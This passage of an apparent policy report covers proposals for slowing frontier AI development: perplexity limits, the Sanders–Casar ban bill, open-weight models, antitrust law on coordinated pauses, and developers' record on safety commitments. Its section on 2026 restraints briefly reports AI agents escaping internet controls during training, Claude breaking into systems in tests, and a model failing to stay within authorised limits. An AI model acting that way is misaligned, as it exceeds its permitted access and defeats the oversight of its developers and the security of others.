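The measure has a serious gap, which Pachocki admits. Perplexity tests how well a model guesses the next token of an existing text, so it doesn't capture what the model can do with time to think. A model might be unable to guess the answer to a long multiplication immediately but still get it right by working through the steps. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from reasoning and other training after the base model was finished. A developer could therefore obey a limit on perplexity alone and still make its models much more capable.

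Comparing developers' models is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of only 2. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests measuring the average per byte instead of per token, which would give both models the same score. But developers also train and test on different data, and this measure doesn't correct for that. A model trained on a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it isn't more intelligent in general.

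Microsoft avoided both testing problems by using OpenAI's evaluation data, with permission, and dividing text the same way OpenAI does. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Few other developers could make this comparison without similar access. Amodei called the measure a step towards a common yardstick, according to Diario TI, but Anthropic had not published its own scores by early December. Mowshowitz thinks legal restrictions after Anthropic's stock-market listing may have prevented the company from doing so. Researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

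A shared limit would hold back the leader first. If developers set it at 0.70, Microsoft could keep improving its base models for some time after OpenAI had to stop. Microsoft therefore gives up little by supporting a limit, and OpenAI's support is more surprising. But OpenAI has not named a first limit, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company has not said what would happen to a developer that broke one. So far, OpenAI has given up some secrecy for this proposal but has not cut back its training.

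Amodei would also block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power and would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency, so he has named no number either. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that such rules can work. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so regulators might endorse dangerous companies. Pachocki's statement that he doesn't know what abilities will appear at 0.70 supports part of their argument.

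Sanders and Casar's bill would avoid this problem by permanently banning superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that a company that broke the ban could be forcibly dissolved and individuals could be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

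Much would depend on the definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. In their press release, a system must exceed human performance across most domains. Today's models already match people at many tasks, so the summary's wording might cover products now on sale. The definition also includes systems capable of disempowering humanity, whatever their general intelligence.

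The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two company employees who support the bill, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Their employers have not backed it. A permanent ban would end the project that frontier developers exist to pursue, and the pause would stop work on their next products much sooner. The bill also faces opposition from President Trump, who told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

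OpenAI's position differs greatly in practice from that of the legislators, Sanders and Casar, although OpenAI says it would prefer no superintelligence to an uncontrolled one. OpenAI would let developers continue up to a limit and raise it when they could show they were ready, whereas Sanders and Casar would stop them now and offer no way to earn permission for superintelligence later.

### Open-weight models

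A developer that runs a model on its own servers can later withdraw it, add a screening program or close the account of someone who misuses it. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options, because deleting the original does not affect any copies people have made, and users don't have to accept a safer replacement. Users can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computation than training the original model.

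Makers of open-weight models have to give up much more than other developers to accept the same limits. OpenAI can sell Astra to the public and keep its hacking features for selected testers. If it published Astra's weights, anyone could try to recover those features. A user who runs a model at home can also leave out its biology screen. To keep a dangerous ability from the public, an open-weight developer may have to remove it during training or not publish the model at all.

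Open-weight developers also attract customers who want to run and modify models without anyone's permission, and compulsory controls on use would remove some of that appeal. Palihapitiya and other critics fear that limits would leave a few closed companies in control of the technology, and Nadella made his support for a slower pace conditional on leaving room for open models. Sacks's complaint about the fixed cost of audits applies most strongly to small developers who adapt somebody else's published model.

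These are good arguments against burdening weak models, but they are less persuasive for a model that could help kill thousands of people. Concentrated power is also a danger, but a government can still act against an overly powerful company, whereas it cannot recall published weights. A reviewer of a powerful open model would have to test it with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. A developer could also run the model on its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if nothing went wrong. Either step would preserve open release for most models.

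Amodei would apply his law only to frontier companies, which would exempt many open-weight developers. But exempting models behind the frontier gets less safe as the frontier advances. An open-weight model 12 months behind the leaders, the upper end of Amodei's estimate for Chinese models, could have Astra's September 2026 hacking abilities by September 2027. By then, those abilities might not be enough to make it a frontier model. The law would still cover it if the threshold were a fixed level of ability, but might not if the threshold rose with the frontier. Staged access to a closed model gives defenders time to fix their software only until an open model catches up.

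A limit on open-weight models could be unusually easy to check if it were based on perplexity, because outsiders can run any text through a published base model and calculate its perplexity themselves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether open-weight developers would accept a shared cap. None is known to have done so.

### Does money explain the pattern?

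Much of the evidence fits the hypothesis. Developers accept screening for biological requests and restrictions on hacking features, which let them keep training and selling. Anthropic's 14-day wait takes up days of research time and need not delay a sale. They most strongly resist the ban, which would stop training, and limits on open weights, which could stop a release completely. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic kept releasing products during its campaign for a slower pace, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November.

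Several cases count against it:

- In 2022 Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, finished training the first Claude and chose not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT some three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* judged that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.
- In 2026 Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and gave up part of its lead.
- OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.
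- Anthropic delayed pre-training by at least six weeks, and also put off the full internal use of one frontier model.

Meta is the opposite kind of exception, since Zuckerberg refuses a shared limit on automated AI research even though it would probably hinder his company relatively little.

In each of the exceptions, where a developer gave up training time or revenue, it set the limit itself and could lift it at any time. Zuckerberg likewise delayed his own model but rejects a delay that others would impose. Control over the limit therefore seems to matter to developers at least as much as what they give up. This also helps explain the resistance over open weights, where a developer may want to decide for itself when to publish but has no control afterwards.

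Incidents can also lead developers to accept limits. OpenAI paused in September after one of its own agents escaped, and a company may have to stop and repair its systems after an escape whatever it thinks about pacing. Anthropic's decisions to withhold the first Claude in 2022 and to delay pre-training in 2026 are better evidence that a developer is willing to make sacrifices for caution, because no known accident forced either decision.

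Amodei's proposed law is the main problem for an explanation based on control. He would let an agency lengthen the waiting period and block training runs, including Anthropic's. But he would give up that power only if his rivals had to do the same, and Anthropic loses no training time until Congress passes the law.

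## Would an agreement among developers to slow down be legal?

In the United States, each developer is free to slow down by itself, but a detailed, binding agreement to slow down together would be risky and might be illegal whatever its motive. Such a contract would let developers act without waiting for Congress, but competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to limit or delay what they produce. No court is known to have ruled on a joint pause in AI development, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other industries.

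### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts ask whether the restraint is unreasonable. They usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without examining the reasons for them. These include fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. Rivals that jointly produce less can charge more, so an output limit can have the same effect as a fixed price.

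A joint pause resembles an output limit because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Customers get new models later, and developers face less pressure to improve existing models or lower their prices. A developer that pauses alone may cause some of the same harm, but it has made no agreement with a rival. As Felstead points out, courts have refused to treat large companies as conspirators merely because they watch each other and behave alike.

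Developers would have to argue that a court should judge their agreement under the rule of reason instead of treating it as illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the body that runs American college sport had limited how many football games universities could televise. The Supreme Court said output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules, and the NCAA lost anyway. Developers would find it hard to claim even this partial exception, because Anthropic can sell Claude without OpenAI's agreement. They could also argue that courts should hesitate to condemn outright a type of agreement that no court has examined.

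A joint pause might be illegal even under a rule of reason analysis. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous for their industry. Developers who want a joint pause make much the same argument about AI.

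Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The scale is different, but a badly designed bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer. Developers might do better to argue that a pause improves the product, for example by giving customers agents that don't break into other companies. A court would then ask why each developer couldn't fix its own agents.

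### Four ways to organise a coordinated pause

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, published in 2023. They would have developers stop when a test finds a sufficiently dangerous capability, instead of on a fixed date. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models.
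3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, with outside help if necessary.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that started the pause.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause or what makes two models "similar". Both questions would matter to a court, since a broader definition of similarity would take more products off the market.

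They describe four versions of the scheme. The last column of the table follows Felstead's analysis of the American law.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with penalties in the contract | The developers together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
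| Mutual auditor | One auditor hired by every developer | The auditor | Between the two above |
| Legal duty | A regulator | The regulator | None for doing what the law requires |

In voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results and face public pressure to stop if the results are bad. The legal risk is low if each developer actually decides on its own whether to pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make their commitments without discussing them with each other first, and that a developer warning others about a dangerous capability should not mention any plan to pause. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's training delay in November were unilateral in form, so they raise little legal concern.

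A conditional commitment is harder to classify. Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so is only a public prediction. But an agreement does not have to be in writing. If a rival replied that it accepted, and both companies then stopped, a plaintiff could argue that the statement was an offer and the reply an acceptance.

A pausing agreement removes the doubt because the developers sign a contract to notify each other of failed tests and stop work together, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. Alaga and Schuett add that a developer could still break the contract and pay the penalty, so even this version might fail.

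With a mutual auditor, each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same outside body. Alaga and Schuett consider this version close to the best balance between what would work and what developers would accept. They hoped that separate contracts would avoid the antitrust problem, though they say they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less hopeful, because if one developer's failed test obliges another to stop, the contracts together work like a joint limit on output. He thinks objective tests that leave the auditor no discretion would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.

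The developers could reduce the risk further by letting the auditor stop only the model that failed. But then they would no longer be coordinating, and a developer whose model failed would have to stop while its rivals continued.

Alaga and Schuett also recognise that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and that if developers used different auditors, one that had fallen behind could trigger a pause to catch up. Competition authorities would worry about such abuse. Alaga and Schuett want transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers to make it harder.

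A legal duty avoids the problem because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but it protects only what the law requires. If Congress set a 60-day wait and the developers agreed among themselves to wait 120, they would need another defence for the extra 60 days.

### Why a credible pause is easier to prove

Felstead identifies a conflict between making a pause work and keeping it lawful. The more firmly developers commit, the easier it is to prove that they made an agreement. To catch and punish cheating, they would need a contract, notices of failed tests, inspection reports and a penalty clause, and a plaintiff could use all of these as evidence.

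The same documents may help developers once the agreement's existence is no longer in dispute. If a court weighs benefits against harms, developers can defend a written limit with published tests and an end date more easily than a private understanding, because the court can see what they gave up and why. Credible terms are therefore most dangerous if the court applies the per se rule, which doesn't allow that weighing. Developers would not know which rule applied until a court decided.

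### Two developers and a shared threshold

Suppose two leading developers agree not to train any model past a shared capability threshold until they can better monitor what their models do. OpenAI proposed something close to this in November, but it called for shared standards and did not announce a deal with anyone.

The plaintiffs would have little trouble proving an agreement, and would call it a naked restriction on output. The developers would reply that they still compete on price, on existing products and on new models below the threshold. If that persuaded the court to apply the rule of reason, the outcome would depend largely on how many serious competitors remained outside the agreement. Until December 2024, American guidelines presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. An agreement between two leaders among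 four or five frontier developers might have failed even that test, which covered ordinary joint research, not agreements to stop.

The phrase "until they have a better way to monitor" is the agreement's weakest point, because the two companies would decide when it ended, and they benefit from less competition. They could improve their case by naming a specific test, letting an outside body judge it and setting an expiry date. They should not exchange prices or release plans, or punish developers that refuse to join. These changes would not guarantee a win, because a court that applied the per se rule would not consider them.

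Losing a lawsuit over a pause would be expensive because successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their damages. In a hypothetical case where a pause made each of 20 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less for six months, customers would lose $240 million and could recover $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal regulators approve of the pause.

EU law starts from a similar position. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A shared training limit fits that description closely. The article also covers "concerted practices", a form of coordination looser than a contract, so developers could be at risk without signing anything. A prohibited agreement is void, so no developer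 could enforce it against another.

Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 leaves room for a justification. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions: it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The two developers could argue that better monitoring is technical progress and that customers benefit from safer models. They would have to prove this, and their argument would run counter to the usual one, since the European Commission's reasons for favouring joint research, which Felstead quotes, include a quicker launch of new products. Even if the US Congress exempted the developers, they would have to comply with European law when selling in Europe.

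### The lawsuit over September's statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay and before the companies had signed any agreement, four customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, the plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow down through their public statements on 12 September, and that the coordination began with the July staff letter. They say a slower pace would make their subscriptions less valuable.

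The plaintiffs object only to the companies agreeing with each other to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

On the public evidence, that agreement looks hard to prove. Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed the general idea of slowing down, which is different from promising a rival to do it, and none of them accepted a common limit or a start date. The plaintiffs might find more evidence in private records, since OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that month that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. No ruling in the case was known by early December, but the speed of the filing alone shows that developers have reason to worry about private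 lawsuits.

### Where do American regulators stand?

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal competition law. In December 2024 they withdrew their joint guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In the spring of 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into possible replacements, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work between AI developers. Felstead wants new guidelines to specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. The agencies are not known to have published any new guidelines by early December.

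Officials were watching AI developers for collusion months before Amodei's September essay. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his staff discussed AI collaboration every day and were open to "creative solutions" but would act against unlawful deals (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). In August, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A coordinated slowdown would reduce the pace of releases that he took as a sign of healthy competition.

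Ferguson responded to Amodei's essay within three days, though he did not name Anthropic and said the opinion was his own. He argued that companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers to new competitors, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He compared the combination to digging a moat.

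The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who by then oversaw its antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the department was considering updating its 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to cover AI. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

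The 2014 guidance would not help much with a slowdown because it covers technical information, such as the signs of a particular attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that developers who discuss release dates, training budgets or the pace of progress come much closer to limiting output. Developers could therefore get clear permission to warn each other about a dangerous model and still not know whether they may agree to stop building similar ones.

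Ferguson's FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, not over a conspiracy to slow down. An anonymous senior FTC official quoted in ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* said the agency was not telling developers to stop, because America had to win the race to superintelligence. Ferguson also became a vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

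The investigation could still affect a mutual auditor. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it also covers METR. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought METR, then called ARC Evals, was the only organisation able to do the auditor's job. If testing several developers brings legal costs, fewer organisations may want to do it.

In its latest guidance, issued on 3 December, the Justice Department told companies how to use AI within existing law. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, but does not mention agreements to slow down.

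### What could make an agreement lawful?

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". His own proposal needs a broader waiver, because one for conversations would not clearly cover an agreement on limits. Lawyers and policy researchers have suggested several other solutions, which differ mainly in who could still sue.

| Remedy | What developers would gain | What would remain uncertain |
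|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A general account of what the agencies would challenge | States and private plaintiffs could still sue, and later officials could withdraw it |
| Advance review | The agencies' view of one specific plan | As with guidance, and only for the plan submitted |
| Wider protection for joint research | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | A court could still find the agreement unlawful |
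| Narrow exemption | No antitrust liability for the conduct covered | How far the exemption reached |
| A legal duty to pause | No need for an agreement | Anything the developers agreed beyond the duty |

Developers could seek advance review now, without a new law, by describing their plan to the Justice Department and asking for a "business review letter", or by asking the FTC for an advisory opinion. A favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs, although a court might find it persuasive. It also might not last, because the leadership of the department's antitrust division has been changing. The division's head left in February, Assefi and then Woodward ran it, and in July Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead it (The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026)).

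Congress could build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which guarantees that courts will judge companies' contracts for joint research or testing under the rule of reason. The act excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell, but Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, temporary and open to review.

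The Law Reform Institute has drafted a full exemption, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. It would let developers exchange information or assistance to prevent a "frontier model risk". This would protect a warning that a model had failed a test. A promise to stop training less clearly counts as information or assistance, so the draft might have to include such promises explicitly.

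### The case against an exemption

Many antitrust specialists think developers don't need special treatment under antitrust law. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing law was adequate. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies could already collaborate legitimately on safety and did not have to coordinate to make safe products. Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

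Others distrust the request itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own interest in the matter, but an agreement among the leading developers could also harm companies like it.

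The specialists quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly rejected an exemption but thought guidance would help. One said industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that keep competitors out. Another worried that if agencies accept safety as a reason to restrict competition, other industries will ask them to accept other social goals too. That respondent also doubted that *Professional Engineers* allows safety to be weighed against competition at all. If it doesn't, guidance that promises to do so could mislead developers about how a court would treat them.

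These objections are strong against a broad exemption or one for work that is already legal, such as sharing test methods. They are weaker against a narrow exemption for slowing down. Kanter is right that a developer can make its own product safer without its rivals, but that does not solve the collective action problem that discourages developers from slowing down alone. One of the Chamber's respondents suggested a better answer, regulating developers before their models cause harm. A law would limit every developer without asking competitors to decide among themselves how much to compete.

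### How much of the caution is about the law?

Developers' legal worry predates September. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety coordination in 2024, long before it proposed a slowdown. One reason for the worry is that even a weak lawsuit can take years to defend against. Legal risk may also partly explain why Amodei wants Congress to set the limits and why OpenAI asks for common standards instead of a contract with named rivals. This is only a guess, since each has other reasons for its choice.

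Antitrust law does much less to explain why developers have done so little on their own. Nothing in the Sherman Act stops Anthropic from waiting 60 days instead of 14 before using a new model to build the next one, or stops OpenAI from naming a level of perplexity beyond which it will not train. Fear of losing ground to rivals better explains why neither company has done so. OpenAI said in September that it did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on shared safety, which suggests its lawyers see room for at least some cooperation.

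Two developers could find out how much the law is holding them back by writing down a specific limit, with a test and an end date, and asking the Justice Department to review it before they signed. If the department refused, they would have good evidence for their case in Congress. No developer is known to have submitted such a plan by early December.

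## Have developers kept their promises, and can anyone check?

A developer that slows down in return for a rival's promise has to judge whether the rival will keep it, and the rival's record on earlier promises is some guide. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that accepted the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined a year later.

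The research team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases and settled the rest with the whole team.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 yeses out of 30, or 83 per cent. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last with 13 per cent, and the average was 53. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers already worked in ways closer to the commitments, in which case signing changed less than one might infer from the scores.

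The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results, and only the lower one fits their other figures. The commitment covers three questions and no company got all three, so the highest possible average is just under 21 per cent, which assumes the other five companies each got two. Weak security would matter in a slowdown, because a developer can't hold back a model that somebody has stolen. The companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34 per cent). Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with a government.

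A "no" in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights. A "yes" can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no such models. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

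The main limit for anyone interested in a slowdown is that none of the 30 questions is about holding a model back, because the commitments never required it. OpenAI's score of 83 per cent shows that it documents its practices well, but is weak evidence of what the company would do if keeping a promise meant losing its lead.

### Promises to stop, explain and report

The Seoul commitments of 2024 include a promise to stop if risks cross a threshold, but each company sets its own threshold, so it is nearly impossible to catch a company breaking that promise. The promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, and several leading developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published one by the February 2025 deadline.

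Companies also promised in Seoul to explain any change of approach in public, but a case from May 2025 shows how little that can require. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, or tiers of safeguards, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections before it had fully defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had revised the 2023 policy in October 2024, and later that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. But it had not written the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise included. Anthropic had technically disclosed that it dropped the promise, in a marked-up copy linked from the policy changes page on its website. The main list of changes on that page didn't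 mention it, so a reader had to compare documents to find it.

Whether a developer has broken a promise can also depend on how the promise defines the models it covers. According to Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Google published the safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model's release in 2025. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI may not have broken its word, because the July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market.

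Outsiders cannot check some promises without a company's private records, such as OpenAI's pledge of at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, said the company had not kept the pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed it in August 2024.

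When public evidence is lacking, researchers can ask the companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) bases its AI safety index, which compares developers' practices, partly on a survey of the companies. In its July 2025 answers, OpenAI said that several outside testers, including METR and Apollo Research, had received early versions of its o3 model. This is useful, but it comes from the company being graded and doesn't show what the testers were free to report. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it was under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

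### What the developers held back in 2026

The developers' restraint in 2026 is better evidence than any of these scores, because they gave something up. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August. The main accounts of OpenAI's later decisions are two news reports from September 2026: Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Several entries concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

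| Restraint | Trigger | Scope | Length | Stated cost | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment; the largest planned run also waited | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | None known | Preparations to release Astra, which began on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Probably Claude's break-ins during tests | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | None known | Other training |
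| OpenAI, September | An agent that got onto the internet during training | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | Open-ended; end date unknown | "A real competitive cost", with no figure | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | The public release planned for October | Indefinite | None known | Work on a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra |
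| Anthropic, pre-training | No incident; security and alignment below the standard it wanted | The start of pre-training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | "Very substantial" in a close race | Smaller-scale research and product releases |
| Anthropic, general release | Misuse detection not yet good enough | Some new frontier models | Until detection improves | None known | Releases of other models |

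Nobody outside the two companies is known to have confirmed that any of these limits took effect as described. Accounts also differ on what triggered OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI linked it to an agent that got past internet controls on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

The first three pauses were responses to accidents, or probably were, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would slow down while everything seemed to be working. In its November statement, OpenAI attributed the September pause to "safety and security work" and didn't mention the escaped agent.

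GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger example because OpenAI gave up a planned release over a failed internal test, before the public version could do any damage. After that summer, though, the company had strong reason to fear another escape.

No known accident prompted Anthropic's pre-training delay, which makes it the clearest case of restraint in advance. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are to follow. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make the weights harder to steal. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

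Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. That is true, but there is one piece of evidence for the delay. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pre-training a new model "for more than a month". It listed this among its business risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But the prospectus is still Anthropic's own account, and readers can't use it to check how long the delay was.

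### Did the pace change after September?

Developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its stock-market listing. Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement by early December, which suggests that OpenAI's September pause had ended or had never covered that model.

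Releases are an imperfect measure of pace, because a company can spend months selling models it trained before it decided to slow down. Training is a better measure, and METR had unusually close access to it at Anthropic, where its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found three unreleased models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The last run therefore finished around or after the time Amodei called for a slower pace.

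METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of it is just as rough. The benchmarks METR used cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement.

Most of the measured speedup happened before Amodei's September essay, and the pre-training delay came after it, so these findings don't show that he was hypocritical. They do give a sense of scale, because six weeks at double speed produces as much work as 12 weeks at the old speed.

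Amodei compares the six-week delay with the gap between American frontier companies, which he says is rarely more than a few months. By that measure the delay is a serious sacrifice. If the gap is three months, six weeks is a little under half of it. A developer two months ahead would keep only a couple of weeks of its lead, and one a month ahead would fall behind.

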